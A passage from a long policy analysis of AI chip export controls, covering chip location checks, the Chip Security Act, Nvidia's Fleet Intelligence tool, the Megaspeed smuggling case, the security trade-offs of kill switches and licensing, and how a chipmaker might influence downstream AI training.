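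| On-site inspection | That chips are in the racks and boxes the inspector examines | Expensive to repeat, and depends on the customer's cooperation |
| Video inspection | That the camera showed the chips | Easier to stage than a visit |
| Company attestation | Who is answerable for the count | Relies on the company's honesty |

An attestation is a signed statement from a company that it still has all its chips. Attestations make sense for a firm with a reputation and assets to lose, but not for a smuggler's shell company, which can sign anything and then disappear. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early amendment to the tracking bill, limited them to companies with American headquarters, and their subsidiaries, that keep continuous and secure control of the chips. Under that rule, Microsoft could certify the chips in its own data centre in Malaysia,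 but a local reseller could not.

The advantage of an on-site inspection is that the inspector can open a box. However, BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that customers can deceive inspectors, and a visit the customer expects is less useful than a surprise one. IAPS suggests routine delay checks, followed by a video call or a visit when something looks wrong. That seems the best arrangement for installed chips, but an inspection may be the only check that works for chips still in their boxes.

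### What the Chip Security Act would require

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make such checks compulsory. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require chips in the export-control categories for advanced AI hardware to have a "chip security mechanism" before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The first deadline would fall 180 days after enactment.

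In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification. CCIA and other industry associations wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, urging lawmakers to have engineers from the industry and from NIST, the government's standards agency, evaluate the technology together before any law required it. The committee nevertheless approved an amended bill on 26 March 2026, and Foster said the vote was unanimous.

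Laiba Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, quotes the committee's text at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Under that text, a mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The 2025 draft also listed company certifications, ping checks and anything else the Commerce Secretary approved. One mechanism is enough, and Commerce chooses it.

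Commerce would have one year to impose the requirement, twice the original period. Mechanisms would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination, but only "to the maximum extent practicable, using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. Under this wording, the Commerce Secretary could order ping checks on every exported accelerator or accept an annual visit, depending on how strict they wanted to be. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, and that a year is too long. The first objection is a good one, although Commerce could fix the problem when it writes the rules.

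The bill leaves out several things that its opponents fear or its supporters might assume:

- It would not require a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page, quotes a clause that excludes both.
- It would not cover chips that stay in the United States. The committee's text applies to products that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country.
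- It would not stop Chinese firms with American operations from buying the same chips there, which BISI says they may do.

Supporters also offered the industry the prospect of more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. The House bill as introduced (copy on Congress.wiki) expresses the hope that better detection of smuggling would allow both. In November 2026 the Commerce Department imposed licence requirements on chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, partly because of smuggling, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. A seller that can show where its earlier shipments are should get those licences more easily, so tracking might now gain Nvidia some sales as well as lose it some.

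By December congressional leaders had agreed to put the Act and two other chip measures in the annual defence bill. The final text had not been published by 4 December, though Eastland's sources expected it within days. She describes a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that Commerce would still have alternatives to ping checks. It is unknown whether the one-year deadline survived. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that attaching the Act to a defence bill has inhibited debate. That is a fair criticism of the procedure, although the committee had considered the bill for ten months before it voted.

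### "Potentially infeasible"

Three weeks before the committee's vote, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, came out against the bill. Its president, John Neuffer, said in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that members could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

The statement describes the bill poorly. The version introduced in 2025 already allowed physical mechanisms, and the 2025 draft amendment listed audits first. Neuffer could fairly reply that Commerce might choose on-chip checks for everybody. But the committee's text requires only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, so Commerce could not mandate an infeasible one.

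Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that when he raised the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they never put it in writing, and no document supports his account. Foster also has an interest in telling the story this way because he sponsors the bill. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster did not ask why the company was not tracking its chips voluntarily.

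But Nvidia's own products make his account easy to believe. In December 2025 an Nvidia official described a feature that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, TRT World reported. The ping check in the bill works on the same principle. When the association called such mechanisms "untested" three months later, Nvidia, one of its largest members, had already demonstrated one.

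A narrower version of the industry's case still holds. Software may work well when customers choose to install it to look after their own equipment, but if the law requires it, it must also work on customers who don't want it to. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published the week before the committee took up the bill, made a more careful objection. It accepted that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but warned that a government mandate would raise doubts about the security and privacy of American technology. That objection concerns whether tracking is wise and does not depend on tracking being impossible.

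### Fleet Intelligence and its 100,000 GPUs

The feature that Nvidia described in December 2025 became Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring system that Nvidia now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese article based on The Register's reporting, explains how it works. Nvidia puts a digital certificate in each data-centre GPU at the factory. Once the server is running, the software collects readings such as power use, temperature, hardware condition and network delay. The GPU signs the readings, and the software sends them to Nvidia's servers for checking. Nvidia and BIS can then compare the result with the site on the export licence.

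The tool was optional for customers when it first appeared. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could help against smuggling. A year later, Nvidia announced the requirement under a heading about combating smuggling and diversion. The underlying method seems to have changed little in that time, but the pressure on the company had changed.

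Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a number that a single neocloud might buy in two purchases. Zakaria estimates that the United States alone has more than 30 million H100-equivalents, counting every maker's chips. Even if Nvidia made only half of those and each monitored GPU is worth three H100s, the monitored chips would equal about 2% of Nvidia's compute in that country and a smaller share of its worldwide total. They would also roughly match the lowest estimate of what smugglers had already taken to China.

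The new requirement should raise this number, and it focuses on Southeast Asia, which has been a hub for diversion. But it applies to neoclouds, so it doesn't cover distributors or shell companies. Nvidia's announcement also sets no deadline by which a customer must connect the chips it receives. Without one, the software can't distinguish chips still boxed in a warehouse from chips that have been removed.

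A reporting deadline would be an easy improvement. Nvidia knows which servers it has supplied chips for, and each chip has its own identity, so it could require every GPU to report within, say, 60 days of delivery. A missed deadline would not prove smuggling, because data centres often open late, but Nvidia would know which chips had not reported and which customer to ask about them. For sales through several resellers, it would need those resellers to pass on the same condition.

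### What happened at Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, which bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, shows the limits of a seller's own inspections. According to El Español, Reuters reported that the former Megaspeed executive whose relationship with Huang drew new attention to export controls had helped send at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. At about $30,000 a chip, the price in the university purchases that C4ADS found, that would be about 250,000 chips. This is well over a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025, though some of the shipments may have happened later. The allegation is unproven, and Megaspeed says it complies with export laws and will cooperate with the American authorities.

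Huang told senators that Nvidia's chips usually reached data centres inside finished computers, which often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up. Nvidia's staff went to inspect the shipments, but Megaspeed blocked some inspections. Huang said Nvidia came to feel that Megaspeed was unwilling to show it every box. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

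Nvidia deserves some credit for looking, noticing that a customer was being evasive, and ending sales to it, apparently without waiting for a government order. But refusing new orders did nothing about the chips already delivered, and Nvidia still did not know where all of them were. Huang had said elsewhere that Nvidia "counted every one" of its GPUs at Megaspeed. He may have meant a different visit, but Nvidia could not look in all the boxes, so it did not have a complete count.

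Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating whether the company or its affiliates had. The Justice Department is also investigating, having taken over an inquiry from the Commerce Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials, Infobae reported, citing The New York Times. Commerce had by then put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, so American companies now face a legal barrier to supplying it, in addition to any restriction from Nvidia's own list.

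Ping checks could not have located a computer still in its box, but a rule that every delivered GPU must report by a certain date would have produced a list of chips that had not reported, rather than an impression about boxes. The checks would not have helped if Megaspeed had installed its accelerators lawfully in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese firms, because the chips would have been where they were supposed to be.

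The episode also raises doubts about whether anyone at Nvidia was responsible for knowing where its chips were. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. Nvidia created the post of chief compliance officer on 30 November and was still considering candidates. Even with better technology, a seller would need someone to read the reports and decide when to stop accepting a customer's excuses.

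Paperwork would do more than software to close some of the remaining gap. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that chip companies strengthen their checks on buyers, require their distributors to do the same, and report these steps to BIS. It also proposed that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. A dishonest reseller could fail to file, but an honest seller further up the chain would have named it as the buyer, so investigators would know whose warehouse to visit before the chips were unpacked.

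## Whether controls built into chips would make them less secure

Nvidia's own software can show which country a running accelerator is in, and the company now makes some customers install it. A chipmaker or a government could go further and build in controls that limit what the chip does or stop it working. Nvidia's main objection is that attackers would use those controls too. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued this in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The objection is strong against a switch that turns chips off remotely but much weaker against a check on where they are.

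### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

Two governments were putting pressure on Nvidia when Reber wrote. In Washington, Senator Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, had told Reuters that he was planning his own bill, which would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products.

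On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20. According to a news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. The idea may have come from remarks like Foster's, but he had described remote disabling as something a new law should require, and nobody has produced evidence that the H20 could be disabled this way.

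Reber's post appeared within a week. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes him as a former US government cybersecurity official. He had to persuade Chinese buyers that Nvidia's chips contained no such controls, and persuade American lawmakers that the chips should never contain them. He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal protections.

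Reber doesn't mention China or any particular bill, or discuss location verification directly. Reuters nevertheless reported his post as a case against it, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), a repost that relays reporting by the news site Semafor. Former congressional staff told Semafor that Nvidia's lobbyists were warning at the time that tracking would create cyber vulnerabilities. Together, the post and the lobbying made location verification sound as dangerous as a kill switch.

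### Reber's arguments

Reber argues mainly that a kill switch would create a single point of failure. Engineers protect important systems with several layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets past one layer still faces the others. With a kill switch, one command stops the machine whatever else protects it. Companies normally hurry to fix security flaws, but a manufacturer that installed a kill switch would be adding one on purpose. As an example of the normal response, Reber cites Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that researchers found in most modern processors and that governments and industry worked together to fix.

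The danger grows with the number of chips that respond to the same command, and Reber lists MRI scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that contain Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia has also lost secrets before. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into its network and leaked two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign software. Criminals soon used them to make malware look like genuine Nvidia drivers, and a leaked key for a kill switch could do far more damage.

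But Nvidia's GPUs already depend on a secret of this kind. They are designed to accept only firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip) signed with Nvidia's secret key. Someone who stole that key and broke into a data centre could probably install firmware that disabled the chips. Signing is still worthwhile, because accepting unsigned firmware would be less secure. A new control should therefore be judged by how much it would add to the existing risk, which varies a lot between controls.

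Reber cites the Clipper Chip as a precedent. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it to encrypt phone calls, and the government announced it in 1993. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Every call began with a block of data containing that call's encrypted key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key, decrypt the block and listen in.

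Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in 1994. The receiving device used a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, to test whether the block was genuine. A caller could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average on the device Blaze tested. The caller could then use the NSA's strong encryption with a block that was useless to investigators.

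The flaw Blaze found let users escape the government's control but did not help strangers listen to them, so the Clipper Chip is better evidence that owners will get around a control than that outsiders will take it over. Critics of chip controls tend to describe the flaw wrongly. Reber writes that it could have let malicious parties tamper with the software, and Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, writes that it allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The stored keys might well have attracted thieves, but too few people used the chip for anyone to find out. O'Grady notes that only one commercial phone ever included it.

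Reber also objects to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent". He accepts diagnostics, monitoring and patching if the customer knows about them and agrees. He rejects a comparison with "find my phone", because the phone's owner controls that feature. A public law would disclose the control to every buyer, so the control would not be a "secret backdoor", which Reber says can never be good. Consent is harder to obtain, because buyers have little choice about a control that every American chip contains.

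He compares such controls to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides you shouldn't be driving. Some American dealers who sell cars on credit have fitted similar devices, which can stop a car from starting if the buyer misses payments. In 2010 police in Austin, Texas, arrested a man who had lost his job at one of these dealerships. They said he had used a colleague's login to disable cars and set off their horns, affecting more than 100 drivers.

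The Austin case is good evidence for Reber, since the dealership had a lawful business reason for the devices and they still gave one angry person power over strangers' cars. But it is evidence only against controls that can stop the machine. If the dealership's system had shown only which country each car was in, the man could have done very little with it.

### Four controls and their risks

People often conflate four proposed chip controls. A chip could report its location, limit certain features, require a renewable licence to run, or shut down on a remote command.

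| Function | Who could trigger it | What an attacker could gain | Which of Reber's arguments apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting location | Whoever runs the servers that check the chips | A rough map of where customers keep their chips, or a way into a server through a software bug | Consent; single point of failure, if one company stores all the records |
| Limiting features | Nobody, if the factory fixes the limit; otherwise whoever can sign a change | Nothing from a fixed limit; from an adjustable one, the power to slow chips or split up a cluster | Consent; the others only if the limit is adjustable |
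| Renewable licence | Whoever issues licences, by refusing one | Free use of smuggled chips, or a slow shutdown of everyone's | All, though owners would have some warning |
| Remote shutdown | Whoever can send a valid command | The power to stop many chips at once | All |

O'Grady's main worry about location checks is that an attacker who found a flaw in them might learn the location of chips in military systems or critical infrastructure, because American chipmakers sell the same accelerators at home and to allies. This would be a real problem if every chip reported its location by default, but much less of one if owners had to install the software, because a military data centre could leave it out. The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would also exempt chips that stay in the United States.

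A central database of chip locations would still attract spies. Nvidia could reduce that risk by leaving the records with customers and letting inspectors ask for them. Its Fleet Intelligence tool seems to work partly this way. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that the tool did not require customers to share locations with Nvidia or the American government by default. Because each GPU signs its readings, a customer could withhold them but would struggle to forge them.

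Nvidia already limits what some of its chips can do. The H800, which it designed for the Chinese market, exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed of the H100. If a limit like that is permanently fixed at the factory, a hacker has nothing to trigger. In 2021 Nvidia also sold gaming GPUs that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, because it wanted the cards to go to gamers. Within weeks it accidentally published a test driver that lifted the restriction on the first of those cards. The hacking group Lapsus$ later demanded that Nvidia remove the limit altogether.

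Nvidia's mining limit shows that the company has been willing to restrict what buyers can do with their own GPUs, and that people will work hard to remove a limit that costs them money. The limit didn't endanger anyone's computer, and Nvidia announced it before selling the first card that had it. An adjustable limit carries more risk. If a chip could exchange data only with an approved group, an attacker who could change the group could halt a training run by cutting the chips off from one another.

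A chip with a renewable licence stops when the licence runs out, without having to receive a signal. Someone who stole the key used to sign licences could write them for smuggled chips, which would defeat the control without harming anyone who had a valid licence. To harm law-abiding owners, an attacker would have to stop the issuer from renewing their licences.

The length of the licence determines how bad that would be. Suppose each licence allows 7.8 × 10²¹ operations, which an H100 could use up in 90 days at its peak speed. If owners renew every 30 days, every chip has at least 60 days of work left. An attacker would have to keep the issuer offline for two months before any chip stopped, and the owners could see the problem coming. But a chip smuggled with a fresh licence could also run for 90 days at peak speed, or for 225 days at 40% of it. A shorter licence would stop smugglers sooner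 but leave everyone else less time to recover from an attack.

Remote shutdown gives owners no such warning, and it would do little against smugglers. A GPU sits inside a server and normally has no internet connection of its own, so the command will never reach it if the owner keeps the server offline. A smuggler would take that precaution, but an ordinary hospital or cloud company might not. Reber's arguments are all correct about remote shutdown.

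### What researchers have designed

In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, set out two designs, which O'Grady summarises. The designs resemble the renewable licence and the approved group of chips in Sastry and colleagues' paper. The first, "offline licensing", lets the owner load a signed file onto the chip without connecting it to the issuer, so the chip doesn't need a permanent channel that a hacker could attack.

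*Secure, Governable Chips*, which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for the think tank CNAS in the same month, proposes a similar mechanism, a secure module on the chip that would check that the firmware was genuine and the licence valid. Aarne and colleagues answer the security objection by saying that such mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor backdoors, and that many chips already contain much of the required technology. O'Grady reads their plan as requiring users to report processing data to manufacturers. That would be much more intrusive than a licence check, and his concern would be justified if a government adopted such a requirement.

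James Petrie, an independent researcher at the time, proposed a cheaper version later in 2024. He argued that a firmware update could add offline licensing to existing chips, probably including the H100, within about a year. He acknowledged that someone with physical access could defeat it, but thought this would be expensive to do reliably to thousands of chips. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), he tried to make physical attacks harder. Each chip would have thousands of small security blocks spread across it, and every block would check the licence independently. A block would issue a random number and accept only a licence signed for that number, so an owner could not reuse an old licence.

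These designs mostly protect the control from the chip's owner, while Reber and O'Grady worry more about protecting the owner from whoever holds the control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and two colleagues, goes further towards addressing that concern. It proposes a separate processor that monitors how an accelerator is used, inside a tamper-resistant case. The whole system would be open source, so buyers and foreign governments could check that it did only what its makers claimed. But updates could change its rules, so whoever approved the updates would have a lot of power over the chips.

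One way to reduce that power is to require several independent signatures. Suppose each of five organisations holds a key with a 5% chance of being stolen, and any three keys together can change the rules. If the thefts were independent, the chance of losing three or more keys would be about 0.12%. The real figure would be higher, because all five might use the same flawed software. But a single leak like Nvidia's in 2022 would no longer be enough to change the rules.

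These designs are still weakest at resisting tampering. In October 2025 a team including researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They then used those keys to undermine Nvidia's system for proving that its GPUs are running in a protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the server, which smugglers always have.

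Location checks are the most developed of the four functions. Nvidia has its own software for them, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says working prototypes already run on H100s. Chips with limited features have been on sale for years. Nvidia also uses a form of licensing in its optional software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines, which gradually restricts what the machines can do without a valid licence. But no chipmaker has announced an accelerator that needs a government's permission to run, and Nvidia says none of its chips has a kill switch.

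### The cost of losing foreign buyers' trust

O'Grady warns that location requirements could lead other countries to buy from alternative suppliers, including Chinese ones. He also expects the requirements to add components, raise power use and slow chips. The effect on performance depends heavily on the design. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that chips already send out readings such as temperature and power consumption, so software could add location with little technical change. The fund campaigns for the bill, but Nvidia has built such software, which supports the fund's view.

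The objection about trust is harder to dismiss. China accused Nvidia of putting remote controls in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and Bloomberg reported later in August 2025 that Chinese officials were urging local companies to avoid the chip. China also wanted those companies to buy Chinese accelerators, so the security complaint may have been partly an excuse, but it would have been accurate if a law had required remote controls.

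A foreign government may worry more about the American president's control over a licensing system than about hackers. Malaysia or Poland could reasonably fear that the United States would refuse to renew their chips' licences during a trade dispute. Better cryptography would not prevent this, because the system would be working as designed. The United States could share the power to issue licences with its allies, or sell chips that kept running unless several governments agreed to stop them. Either change would reassure buyers but make it harder to act quickly against a smuggler.

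Location checks give Washington much less power over a buyer, because they cannot interrupt its work. The response of foreign neoclouds to Nvidia's new requirement should help show whether the checks will still drive customers away.

### Foster's operating licences

The Chip Security Act would help locate smuggled accelerators but would not disable them. O'Grady feared that it would lead to further controls. The Senate bill he examined told the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, and he concluded that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. That overstates the provision, which called only for a study, but he was right that some lawmakers want controls that can disable chips.

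Foster is one of them. According to Infobae's account of his November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, he will propose a stricter law in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. According to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, a Hebrew account of the same interview, a chip would need an active licence to run. This is close to the boot-up rule he described to Reuters in 2025, which the Chip Security Act leaves out.

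The danger of O'Grady's plan will depend on details he has not published. If a chip checked its licence only at startup, a problem with the issuer could prevent a restart but could not interrupt a training run or hospital scan already under way. An hourly check would come much closer to a kill switch. The danger also depends on whether the rule would cover chips in the United States, since failures there could affect the American systems he wants to protect.

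Foster has a fair argument that a location check reveals a theft only after it has happened, while a licence could make a stolen chip useless. But the people he most needs to stop, organised smugglers with plenty of money and physical possession of the chips, are also the most likely to defeat a licence check. Congress would have good reason to ask independent experts to attack working prototypes before requiring licences on every advanced chip.

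### A required tool and the user's consent

Reber's post defends "optional software features, controlled by the user". Nvidia has since made one such feature, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory, first for its official cloud partners in Southeast Asia and then, as it announced on 30 November, for all neoclouds outside the United States.

The two positions are mostly consistent on security. Fleet Intelligence is software rather than a circuit in the chip, Nvidia tells customers about it, and nothing Nvidia has published suggests that it can disable a GPU. It therefore avoids the danger Reber warned about most, a permanent flaw that could let a stranger shut down someone else's computer.

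Nvidia can make its positions on consent consistent only by weakening what Reber meant. A neocloud in Malaysia that must accept the tool to buy Nvidia's chips consents in a sense, but the tool is hardly optional. If accepting a condition of sale counts as consent, then someone who buys a chip under a published tracking law has consented too. Nvidia could reply that a company can withdraw a faulty requirement faster than Congress can amend a law. That is a good reason to let the Commerce Department update the technical rules, which the Chip Security Act would do by leaving the choice of mechanism to the department.

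This makes Nvidia's lobbying look worse. According to Freedom Bunker, the company told congressional staff in 2025 that locating chips would require entirely new technology, and it privately demonstrated its own location software for months before confirming it that December. Nvidia may have believed that a mandatory hardware mechanism would be riskier than software a customer could remove. But lawmakers had also heard that location tracking itself created vulnerabilities, and Nvidia now requires customers abroad to use it.

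If a customer switches the software off, Nvidia could still refuse further sales, withdraw technical support or report the customer to BIS, all without altering the chip. Those penalties would work best on a neocloud that needs more accelerators next year.

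## Whether a seller can see or influence what is trained on its chips

Even if Nvidia could locate every accelerator it has sold, it would know little about what customers compute on them. Its best clue to what a customer might train is the size of the order, which it knows before delivery.

### What Nvidia can work out from an order

The number of chips a buyer needs follows from the size of the training run:

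chips = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

California's SB 53 applies to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A laboratory would need roughly 37,000 H100s running at 35% of peak speed to finish a run of that size in 90 days.

American export rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which makes it easy to repeat the calculation for newer chips. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on. Dividing TPP by 16 therefore gives the speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training. The ratings below come from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The B200 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

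| Chip | TPP | 16-bit operations a second | Chips for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 37,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 16,000, or 227 racks of 72 |

A lab that did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers could need as few as half as many chips, and Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would reduce the number again. If Nvidia decides to examine large orders more closely, it should set the threshold in total processing performance (TPP), because a fixed number of chips would go out of date with every generation.

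Huang said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000, so 16,000 would cost roughly $490 million to $650 million. Nvidia's sales staff will know who is placing an order that large. Looking for such orders is a decent way to find companies that could train a frontier model quickly, but it misses companies that rent chips and those willing to train more slowly, since 8,000 chips would finish the same run in six months. A buyer could also split its purchases between several server makers, although Nvidia could catch some of that by adding up each buyer's orders over a year.

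False alarms would also be common, because a neocloud might buy 16,000 chips to run other people's chatbots. The largest customers would trigger the alarm constantly. One gigawatt of systems, a tenth of what OpenAI and Nvidia planned in their letter of intent, is about 500,000 accelerators at two kilowatts each. If those were B200s, OpenAI could do 30 runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time, and Nvidia would learn nothing new about OpenAI from the order.

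Nvidia can sometimes learn whether its chips are for training. It sells networking equipment as well as GPUs, and a customer that wants thousands of chips to work on one model needs a very fast network between them, so an order for that equipment can be a clue. Customers may also tell Nvidia their plans. When OpenAI announced a new investment from Nvidia in February 2026, it said the arrangement included three gigawatts of capacity for inference (running finished models) and two gigawatts for training. But a customer can move chips from one use to the other without telling Nvidia, and some training now involves a great deal of inference, because the model practises tasks and learns from the results.

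A seller cannot tell from an order how carefully the customer trains its models. A laboratory that spends six months testing a model could place the same order as one that spends a week.

### What else Nvidia knows and controls

Nvidia's most useful power is deciding who gets chips first when there aren't enough. It already ranks customers publicly by promising "first and best access" to buyers in the United States and allied countries, so it could in principle also give some weight to safety practices. This would matter most to a young laboratory that needed chips this year. It would not affect chips a customer already had, and Nvidia would lose most of this power if supply caught up with demand.

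The best evidence that Nvidia can influence its customers' customers is from November 2026, when it warned neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49% of their business. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* describes this as a requirement that 51% come from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia was telling companies that had already bought its chips whom they could rent them to. It could tell them to ask about safety in the same way, although neoclouds may have listened mainly because American law backed the warning.

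Nvidia also helps its biggest customers design their clusters, so its engineers can learn how many chips a customer plans to link together, and often when. This is better information than an order gives, but confidentiality agreements presumably cover most of it, and a customer that expected Nvidia to pass it to a government might stop sharing it.

Nvidia has a continuing connection to the chips it has sold through their software, and it has used software licences to restrict customers before. In 2017 it changed the licence for its GeForce gaming drivers to forbid most use in data centres, which pushed companies towards its more expensive GPUs. A licence for new data-centre software could likewise require the user to follow a safety framework. Enforcing it would be awkward because the customer could keep using the old version. Refusing security updates would be a bad penalty because it would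 make the laboratory's models easier to steal. The readings that Fleet Intelligence collects, such as power use, might help to tell training from inference, but customers don't have to share them by default.

When Nvidia rents out computing power itself, it can see as much of its customers' activity as a cloud company can, and it can cut them off. Its rental service, DGX Cloud, launched in 2023 and runs largely in other companies' data centres. Press reports in 2025 said that Nvidia was turning much of that capacity over to its own researchers. So the service over which Nvidia has the most control is one that few frontier developers depend on.

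Nvidia's investments in AI developers give it less leverage than they appear to. It put $30 billion into OpenAI's 2026 funding round, which buys about 3.5% of the company at the round's $852 billion valuation. Huang said soon afterwards that Nvidia was unlikely to invest the full $100 billion in the letter of intent. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying computing capacity that runs on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also joined xAI's funding round in January 2026, shortly before SpaceX bought xAI, so its stake is now presumably a small part of a much larger company.

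A shareholder with a few per cent cannot order a laboratory to delay a model, but before it invests it can ask for terms, such as a right to hear promptly about serious safety incidents. Nvidia could have asked for such terms, but it hasn't mentioned any in its public statements about the investments. Nvidia also gains when the laboratory grows, which gives it a reason not to press very hard.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, gives it influence over models after they are trained. The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026) reported that Nvidia promised to leave the site open. Nvidia could still require developers to publish safety tests with the most capable models, or remove a model that proved dangerous. These measures would not affect the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not released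 for download. Developers could also publish rejected models elsewhere, so Nvidia's main power would be to make dangerous models harder to find.

### What a contract could require

A sales contract could do more than any of these informal pressures. Besides asking for a safety framework, Nvidia could require buyers above a set size to give notice of training runs over 10²⁶ operations and report serious incidents within a few days. A chip sale can also carry duties about who uses the chip later. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales (Federal Register, 2026) requires know-your-customer checks that also keep out unauthorised remote users, although the government imposed that condition.

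A condition of sale is harder to enforce after a resale. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court considered discounted toner cartridges that Lexmark sold on condition that buyers neither refilled nor resold them. The Court held that Lexmark could not use its patents to enforce the condition once it had sold a cartridge, which left it with whatever contract rights it had against the original buyer. The same reasoning would apply to an accelerator. Nvidia could sue a server maker that broke its promise, but would have little claim against a neocloud that had promised it nothing. To bind later buyers, Nvidia would need every reseller to write the condition into its own contracts, or would have to put the condition in a software licence that each user accepts directly.

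The likeliest penalty for a breach, refusing the next order, would frighten a growing laboratory much more than one that had just finished building.

Competition law would limit how Nvidia used such terms. American companies may generally choose their customers, a principle that goes back to *United States v. Colgate* (1919), so Nvidia acting alone could probably turn away laboratories with no safety framework. Agreeing with AMD to do so would be much riskier. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order against a guild of dress designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, although the guild argued that the copying was wrongful. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. Chipmakers that jointly boycotted a careless laboratory would have to make a similar safety argument. They could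 ask the Justice Department for its opinion first.

Nvidia's market share creates legal risk even when it acts alone. Both American and European law restrict a dominant company's use of sales terms to shut out rivals, and European law can also forbid it to treat similar customers differently. If Nvidia enforced a safety condition against a laboratory that trained mostly on Google's chips but waived it for OpenAI, it would invite a complaint. Nvidia could reduce the risk by publishing one threshold for all customers and letting an outside auditor judge compliance. American law also generally bars one company from having representatives on the boards of two competitors, so Nvidia, which owns stakes in rival laboratories, could not take seats at both OpenAI and Anthropic to oversee their safety work without legal risk.

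### The remote-access rule

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the closest the law comes to regulating downstream training. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

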